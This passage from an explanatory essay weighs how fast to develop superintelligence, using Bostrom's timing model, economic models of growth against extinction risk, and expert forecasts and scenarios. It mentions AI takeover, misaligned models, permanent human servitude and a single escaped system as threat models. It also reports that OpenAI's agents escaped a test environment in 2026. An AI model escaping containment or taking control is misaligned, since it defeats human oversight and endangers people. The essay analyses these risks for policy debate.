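Bostrom also considers letting people shorten Phase 1. Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and Phase 1 would normally take five years, with 5 percent progress a year. He finds it best to skip Phase 1 entirely, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The table compares this plan with the alternatives, using his death rates.

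| Plan | Years until launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, then pause | 6.3 | 20% | 68% |
| Rush, then pause | 1.3 | 26% | 72% |
| Normal speed, no pause | 5 | 39% | 54% |
| Rush, no pause | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Rushing and then pausing, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", gives the average person a better chance of reaching the new era but gives humanity a worse chance of surviving. If competition forces an immediate launch instead of a pause, rushing is worse for existing people too, so on these numbers it helps them only if the pause is at least 55 percent likely. If the risk today is 80 percent or more, shortening this five-year Phase 1 is no longer worthwhile in Bostrom's model.

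Gan's model usually favours pausing early, while Bostrom's favours pausing late. The models differ mainly in when the danger occurs. Keeping a finished system in the lab adds danger in Gan's model but not in Bostrom's main model, where AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in 2026 shows that AI can do harm before anyone chooses to release it, which makes a long pause at the end less attractive than in Bostrom's main model. Bostrom partly accounts for this danger by assuming that the ordinary death rate doubles during the pause, in case nearly finished systems help people make bioweapons or start wars. If the risk today is 20 percent and Phase 1 lasts five years at 5 percent progress, this assumption shortens the best pause from 9.4 to 3.6 months.

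### How many people die while waiting

Bostrom's assumed death rate is too high for short delays. At 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year of waiting. But he also says 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent. His rate implies an average of 40 remaining years, which is reasonable, but most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. Assuming a constant death rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years.

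The launch rule depends on the death rate during the wait. Lowering that rate to 1 percent a year, which is still slightly high, raises the best delay from 0.7 to 8.6 years with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress. The lower death rate has less effect with a 3 percent discount rate and a doubled quality of life, because impatience then matters more than mortality. In that case, the best delay rises from zero to 1.6 years at a 20 percent risk, and from 6.7 to 10.3 years at a 50 percent risk.

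The lower death rate also weakens the case for rushing. In the two-phase example, a person's chance of surviving becomes 73 percent with rushing and 75 percent at normal speed, assuming a pause in both cases. Discounting and a better life after the launch can still make rushing slightly preferable.

Better medicine could lower the death rate further without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a launch at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but said that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments might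 not reach most of the world. The main results do leave this possibility out, although even a likely breakthrough would matter less if it were decades away.

### How much the 1,400 years matter

Several commenters thought the assumed life extension produces the result. One said that assuming a million or a billion years instead would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", and that his models with discounting and curvature don't recommend an immediate launch in all such cases even if people could live for a billion years.

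The commenter's claim is wrong even in the simple waiting model. With a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, raising life expectancy from 1,400 to a billion years shortens the best delay only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. The launch rule contains m0 − m1, and m1 is already so close to zero that reducing it further makes little difference.

The best delay is longer, however, if superintelligence extends life by much less. With a 20 percent risk, 10 percent progress and Bostrom's original death rate, the best delay is 0.7 years for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, 2.5 years for 200 years, and 10.8 years for 60 years. The result depends on whether superintelligence can largely stop people from dying of old age, but not on how many centuries they live afterwards. It also depends on everyone getting the treatment soon after the launch. If clinical trials and manufacturing take another decade, people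 will keep dying in the meantime, which reduces the benefit of launching early.

### Extinction and future people

Bostrom notes that his figure for the risk of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of humanity. But in the second case, the survivors could rebuild and have children. One commenter complained that Bostrom ignores the difference between dying oneself and leaving no recognizable posterity. Another pointed out that AI could do something worse than kill people, such as trap them in permanent servitude.

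The formula can account for both objections by treating a failed launch as worse. Suppose a failure kills each person and also harms them as much as losing another 1,400 years of life would, either because they care about humanity's survival or because failure could mean extreme suffering. Then each percentage point of risk counts double. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, the best delay rises from 0.7 to 7.3 years, even at Bostrom's original death rate.

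A commenter who reproduced the model calculated how long existing people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With the same risk and rate of progress, the best delay for existing people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they waited 11 years instead, they would still expect to live 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. They can wait this long because life expectancy changes slowly near its peak, so a launch several years after the best date is only slightly worse for them. The commenter also found that Bostrom's table of delays misprints the best delay for a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress as 14.3 years instead of 31.4.

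People disagree about how much anyone would give up for future generations. One commenter argued that concern for the distant future is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom says that governments mostly act as if they want to benefit existing citizens. Another commenter replied that favoring existing citizens is different from being indifferent to extinction, and that nearly any politician would call it a disaster if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. That seems right, and even a modest concern for future people, far less than counting them equally, is enough to justify the 11-year delay.

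### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He points out that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's paper despite a 95 percent risk. In the basic waiting model, immediate launch is best at that risk only if safety research makes no progress. With progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 16.9 years, and with 10 percent a year it is 15.5 years.

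Häggström also argues that most people's preferences differ greatly from those in the model. He predicts that an average person would be appalled by an offer to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He has no survey to support this, and people accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits when they drive or have elective surgery. They might still object to imposing such a risk on everyone else. The model cannot account for that objection because it only adds up years of life.

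Häggström's strongest criticism is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When a LessWrong commenter raised a similar worry about ignoring the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient can have the final say about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it would still be wrong for a surgeon to operate without the patient's consent, even if the odds were good.

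Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying maximizes the life expectancy of existing people under certain assumptions. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, partly because a badly executed pause could backfire. But he sums up his findings in a slogan that recommends moving quickly, and readers will remember the slogan more easily than the assumptions.

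Asking for consent would take time, but the delay might do existing people little or no harm. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date under Bostrom's original formula is already more than nine years away, which leaves ample time to hold votes.

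## Weighing economic growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's model counts years of life and treats greater wealth only as an improvement in the quality of those years. Economists more often begin with wealth and ask how much extra consumption (the goods and services people use) would make up for a given risk of extinction. To answer this, they estimate the value of life in terms of consumption, based on what people give up to avoid small risks of death.

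A common US estimate of the value of a life is about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes each year.

### How long to accept the danger

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), contains the best-known calculation. Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year people use it, but also brings a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who maximizes everyone's expected wellbeing, chooses how long to use it. For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and risk happen at once. If humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

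Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth v times consumption. At today's value of 6, the expected loss is 6 percent, so the planner continues. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when

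v = 10% / 1% = 10

Utility curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses value, determines how soon that happens. Economists measure it with a number, γ. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ, so the dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much when γ is 2. If c is consumption relative to today's, then

γ = 1: v = 6 + ln(c)

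γ = 2: v = 7c − 1

With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, over which the planner accepts a 33 percent risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, under either curvature the planner never uses AI.

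Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk. In the same model with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average would want to use AI for about 18 years, at a total risk of 17 percent. Most of the world consumes less than the average American, so a planner for the whole world might accept more risk than Jones's figures suggest, if the growth reached poor countries.

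### When AI also saves lives

In Jones's richer model, AI poses a risk of extinction only once, when people adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept under four assumptions about what success would bring.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
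|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling whenever curvature is above 1. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. People today are therefore at 6 out of a possible 7, and ordinary growth would bring them closer to 7 anyway.

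A lower death rate has no such ceiling, since it adds whole years of life. With a curvature of 2, halving the death rate without extra growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent, and faster growth raises that by only three percentage points. Unless curvature is low, the economic argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on AI extending lives. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should be far more cautious than Bostrom's results suggest.

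Jones also finds that a planner who cares more about the future can accept more risk. When he lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves them. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner gives great weight to the extra people. Jones argues that the result doesn't require endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the planner still accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. But the population doubles in that example. If the world can support only a certain number of people, longer lives have to mean fewer births, and total wellbeing need not rise.

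### How far curvature can push the answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over running the economy. If people keep control, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If AI takes over, consumption grows much faster, unless the AI is misaligned, in which case everyone dies at once. The table shows their results for 30 percent growth after a takeover and a discount rate of 3 percent. The last column shows the acceptable risk under Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

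| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | Highest acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 379 years | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner treat a curvature of 1.5 as realistic. At that value, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction in return for 30 percent growth. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner would adopt it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. Raising the growth rate from 5 to 40 percent increases the acceptable risk only from about 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

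At a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mostly because of how they value life. They measure consumption relative to the minimum needed to survive, and their figures match a world where people consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5 and 47,000 years at a curvature of 2, which is so high that nobody who valued life that much would take a slightly dangerous job for slightly higher pay.

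The last column of the table is therefore more believable. Raising curvature from 1 to 2 still cuts the acceptable risk from 59 to 8 percent. But people could disagree about whether AI meets an 8 percent limit, while almost anyone's estimate of the risk would exceed a limit of about one in 87,000.

### The price of one year's delay

These limits have the same weakness as Bostrom's 97 percent figure, because they compare using AI now with never using it. Growiec and Prettner say their framework cannot find the best rate of growth. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk, but he does not model this.

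The option to wait changes the answer a lot. In Jones's case with a curvature of 2, 10 percent growth and half the death rate, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 29 percent. If the risk is 20 percent today, using AI now is therefore better than never using it. But if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait about 13 years, until the risk is 5 percent.

In the same model, suppose that the risk today is 4 percent and the economy keeps growing at 2 percent during a one-year delay. The table shows how many percentage points of risk the delay must remove to be worthwhile.

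| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A year of waiting that lowered the risk from 4 percent to below 2.9 percent would therefore be worthwhile in all four cases. In Gan's fitted model, a year's pause cuts a 5 percent risk to about 1.9 percent, which is enough to meet this threshold. If safety research is much less productive than Gan's fit implies, the delay might not be worthwhile. People who disagree about curvature could still agree on a short delay if they thought it would make AI much safer.

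Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* gives Jones's model the option to pause. In the version with code corrected in August 2025, pausing is optimal in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

A society can also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person ($85,000).

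How much to spend on safety also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

1. By the time the danger arrives, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting.
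2. Removing half a percentage point of risk is therefore worth 0.005 × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP.
3. Spending is worthwhile if this value, times the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, times the number of years available, is more than 1. Here it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.
4. Since each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the best amount turns out to be 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

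The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Nobody knows how much safety spending reduces the risk, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. In those simulations, the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent and everything else matched the main case, it would be best to spend nothing.

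These sums are too large for the exact percentages to be much use as a budget, because a research field can't absorb a tenth of the economy in its first year. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to reduce risk. If a slowdown costs 1 percent of GDP and removes as much risk as spending 5 percent of GDP on research, the slowdown is the better choice. If the figures are reversed, a government should fund the research and let AI development continue at full speed.

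Growiec and Prettner get a much higher figure because they calculate the most that people would pay to remove a risk completely. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This figure measures how much is at stake, but not how much money safety researchers could use well.

### Getting through the danger faster

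In Jones's models, a society that refuses AI is safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a society that already has dangerous technology. In their basic model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, so a society that progresses faster spends less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose that technology has to pass through two dangerous stages before it becomes safe. At the normal pace each stage lasts 50 years, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year in the first and 0.5 percent a year in the second. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, which gives a 26 percent risk of catastrophe. If all technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, so the cumulative hazard falls to 0.15 and the risk to 14 percent. Faster progress nearly halves the total risk, although people might well conclude that it was a mistake between years 25 and 50, when they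 face five times the yearly risk they would have faced at the normal pace.

If technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and temporarily speeding up progress doesn't change that. Stopping progress doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its 1924 level of technology. The yearly risk might fall, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

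Wealth gives some reason to expect that the danger will eventually fall. In their second model, technology A sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume a share x of it, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard is

constant × A^α × x^β

where β is larger than both α and 1. For example, let α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they give up 29 percent of what they could consume, the hazard stays the same and they still consume 41 percent more than before. If they give up half, the hazard halves and they are no poorer than when they started.

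Rich people have more reason to choose safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The hazard can therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, a pattern that economists call a *Kuznets curve*. This shift towards safety is stronger when the utility function is highly curved, meaning that the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. High curvature makes Jones's planner refuse a risky AI, but it can also support faster growth in general, because a society that gets rich sooner also starts protecting itself sooner.

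The latest version of the paper concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk "may easily be high". Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and more likely to survive.

### When speed makes the total risk worse

The argument can fail if safety improves with time instead of with technology. Suppose the hazard starts at 10 percent a year, rises in proportion to technology, and falls with the square of elapsed time as laws and institutions improve. If technology grows roughly with the square root of time, the total risk of a catastrophe is 18 percent. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, a catastrophe is certain. Delay helps in Gan's model for a similar reason.

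Speed also does not reduce step hazard, the danger of each new advance. A commenter on an early draft, in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suspected that faster growth would shorten the dangerous period but make each year more dangerous, leaving the total risk about the same. This is right if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurrying makes advances more dangerous, the total rises. For example, if doubling the speed of research halves the number of months it takes but makes each month four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles.

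Governments also have to respond well. The planner in the model adjusts safety policy immediately, while a fast takeoff might end before a real government could pass a law. Rich countries may also build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, even if they value safety highly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that only extreme policy failures make faster growth more dangerous in their model, but an arms race over AI could be such a failure.

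Most importantly, their main result, like Ord's formulas, assumes that everything speeds up together, so it is weak evidence for speeding up AI alone.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, studies a case where the benefits are better measured. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science also gives terrorists the means to engineer deadly viruses sooner. If defences come from AI, which advances on a separate schedule, then speeding up biology gives terrorists more time before the defences arrive.

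Clancy finds that, leaving aside risks to civilization itself, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 percent of people each year, or 12 million at today's population. Forecasters expect far fewer deaths. When extinction is included, the answer depends on whose forecasts are right and how much the future is worth. Subject experts' extinction forecasts are 140 times as high as those of *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, not speeding up science is better if the future is worth more than 100 years of present-day wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth enormously more.

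Clancy deliberately leaves out the dangers of AI, so these numbers aren't enough to determine how fast AI should advance. But they show that even a technology with very high average returns can be worth slowing down if it adds a small risk of extinction and people care about what happens after the next century.

### Adopting AI gradually

Society can also develop a technology at full speed but adopt it slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. As Jones summarizes their result, delaying adoption can be best when a technology has large benefits and large harms, and some of the harms are irreversible. In their model, society learns about the harms over time, so waiting can prevent irreversible damage.

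In an invented example, a technology has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. Otherwise it brings no benefits and does permanent damage worth 500 if the whole economy adopts it. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Society could instead use it in a tenth of the economy for a year, find out whether it is harmful, and then either adopt it everywhere or stop. This gives up 9 of the benefits but limits the damage to 50:

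0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50 = 76.9

Faster adoption becomes better if people can undo most of the harm. If a year of full adoption did damage worth only 50, and the trial a tenth of that, adopting everywhere would be worth 85 and the trial 81.4. Faster adoption is also better if people learn nothing from the trial and go ahead anyway, because the trial's value then falls to 31.9.

The trial is also worth only 31.9 if a single escaped system can do all the damage, because using AI in fewer places then offers no protection. Gradual adoption therefore protects better against harms that grow with use, such as fraud or dependence on unreliable systems, than against an AI takeover. To prevent a takeover, people would have to slow development itself or make the systems safer before running them.

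Gan notes a related result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who compare rules for a society that doesn't know how it will learn about a technology's dangers. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee is a speed limit that adapts as people learn. Such a limit could allow fast adoption where the evidence is good while keeping other uses small.

Each assumption in the table favours one speed if everything else stays the same.

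| Assumption | Speed it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature is 1 or less | Faster | Extra wealth stays valuable even for rich people |
| Curvature is 2 or more, and AI mainly brings wealth | Slower | People have little to gain and everything to lose |
| AI greatly lowers death rates | Faster | Extra years of life add value that extra wealth can't |
| A year's delay removes several percentage points of risk | Slower | The safety gain outweighs the lost growth and lives |
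| Danger depends on the level of technology, and all technology speeds up together | Faster | People spend less time at dangerous levels |
| Safety improves with time instead of with technology | Slower | Dangerous technology arrives before the protection |
| Hurrying makes each advance more dangerous | Slower | The total danger of the advances rises with speed |
| Dangerous technology speeds up but defences don't | Slower | People are exposed for longer |
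| Small trials reveal irreversible harms that grow with use | Slower adoption | People can stop before the damage spreads |
| People can undo the harms, or trials reveal nothing | Faster adoption | Waiting loses benefits and prevents little damage |

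## Using expert forecasts and written scenarios

Formal models of the transition cover only a few outcomes, mainly deaths, consumption and extinction. To compare the effects of speed on inequality, democracy or work, people usually rely on expert forecasts or on *scenarios*, which are detailed stories about how the future might go. Forecasters give probabilities but often say little about how one event leads to the next. Scenarios describe those steps, but they rarely include an estimate of how likely the whole sequence is.

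### Forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

The most detailed economic forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

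Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shrink years of research into months or days.

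Respondents then estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to pick each description as the best match for reality. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They may have seen a lower chance than 14 percent of everything in the rapid description coming true, because a world could fall short of it and still be closer to it than to the moderate one. *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the institute's regular expert panel in 2025, reported a 23 percent chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures. A commenter objected that this misreported the answers.

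Participants also forecast how the economy would do in each scenario. The table shows the economists' median answers.

| Outcome in the US | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of economic output that goes to workers, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income after inflation, 2050 | $91,900 | $95,100 | $100,000 |
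| Average life satisfaction out of 10, 2050 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The unemployment rate changes little because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In early 2025, 62.6 percent of adults were working or looking for work. The economists expected that share to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 in the slow scenario and 55 percent in the rapid one. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth in the rapid scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023. Their forecast without assuming any scenario was 75 percent.

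The typical household is about 9 percent richer in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but the rich gain more, and people rate their life satisfaction 0.2 points lower. Which scenario is better therefore depends on whether one judges by income or by life satisfaction, though the difference in life satisfaction may be too small to matter.

In the rapid scenario, AI professionals expected growth of 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5 percent. Both figures are far below the 30 percent that Growiec and Prettner assume. The economists expected shortages of energy and chips and slow adoption of AI by companies, as had happened with electricity and personal computers. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may also have stuck too closely to the historical data that the survey displayed prominently.

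Learning whether the rapid scenario for AI progress had come true would remove only about 5 percent of the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. The figure is low partly because they thought the scenario was unlikely, but it would stay below 10 percent even if the scenario had a 50 percent chance. The economists disagreed with each other about growth almost entirely because they disagreed about what AI of a given capability would do to the economy.

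### Whether the differences are causal

The gap between 59.2 and 55 percent amounts to about 11 million people. The researchers round this to 10 million jobs and attribute the loss to AI. But they warn in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slow ones in other ways, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

Forecasters might imagine that slow progress results from, for example, a war over Taiwan, which would also damage the economy directly. Their forecasts would then exaggerate how much growth a deliberate slowdown would give up. The scenarios also describe the state of AI in 2030, but not how long it took to get there or how fast it improves afterwards, so they are more useful for comparing arrival dates than for comparing takeoff lengths.

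The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its panel about dangers, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. In this survey, a catastrophe means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, so an AI takeover that killed nobody would not count.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
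| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert also saw about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming a scenario, the experts expected the number of authoritarian countries among those ten economies to stay about the same.

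The institute says that comparing the scenarios partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. The experts' written explanations give this some support, because optimists and pessimists agreed on a causal claim, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But part of the fivefold gap could still come from other differences between the worlds the experts imagined.

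The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent in the rapid scenario, which leaves roughly 5 percent for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, they attributed about 30 percent of the total risk to AI. If that share corresponds to the 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, other causes again add up to about 5 percent. Medians don't combine exactly, but the experts don't seem to expect rapid progress to protect people much from other dangers. This weakens one of the main arguments for speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work.

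We can use these forecasts in a rough version of Jones's calculation. In the forecasts, median income in 2050 is 8.9 percent higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and the risk of an AI catastrophe by then is 4 percentage points higher. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a lasting income gain of 8.9 percent makes up for an extra 1.5 percent chance of dying. Rapid progress is therefore better only if a catastrophe would kill less than about 37 percent of people on average. The experts forecast only whether deaths would exceed 10 percent, so we can't tell from their answers which speed is better. The calculation also applies US incomes to a global risk, leaves out cures and future generations, and assumes that the speed of progress causes the differences in income and risk.

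### The pace that AI researchers prefer

Asking researchers which speed they want avoids some of these problems but mixes their predictions with their values. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 675 researchers said what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent a faster one. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so they didn't have to worry that slowing down would let a rival get ahead.

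*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that three years later, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure a change in opinion, and researchers' preferences may have changed little. In 2023, 62 percent already wanted progress at that year's speed or slower. AI progress has sped up since, so anyone who still wants the 2023 pace would now have to favour a slowdown.

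People who work on AI safety are more worried. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Most people attend such a summit because they already think the danger is serious, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

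Attendees who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but differences in expected dates accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates. The correlation also comes from comparing people with different beliefs about the world, rather than one person's estimates for a slow and a fast transition. Someone who thinks AI is easy to build and hard to control will give an early date and a high risk even if they think a delay would achieve nothing.

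### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

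Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94 percent by September. The biggest miss was in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts published in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

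Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7 percent. They were also close on most of the other tests, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd attributes the larger errors to the fact that nobody knew in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. He often assumed a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

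This record is a good reason to give the rapid scenario more than 14 percent, but that barely changes the economists' growth forecast. With their original probabilities, average growth from 2025 to 2029 is

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

If the rapid scenario has a 50 percent chance and the slow one 10 percent, the average rises to 2.9 percent. The average would change much more only if the economists are wrong about how rapid AI affects growth. Nobody can check that part of the forecast until something like the rapid scenario happens.

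Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This gives some support to the economists who expect slow adoption, but the effects of AI that assists workers may be a poor predictor of the effects of AI that replaces them. People who underestimated what AI could do may also underestimate its benefits and dangers once it becomes more capable.

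### Three sets of scenarios

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, a committee of company leaders and government officials learns in October 2027 that OpenBrain's best model is probably misaligned. The committee must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

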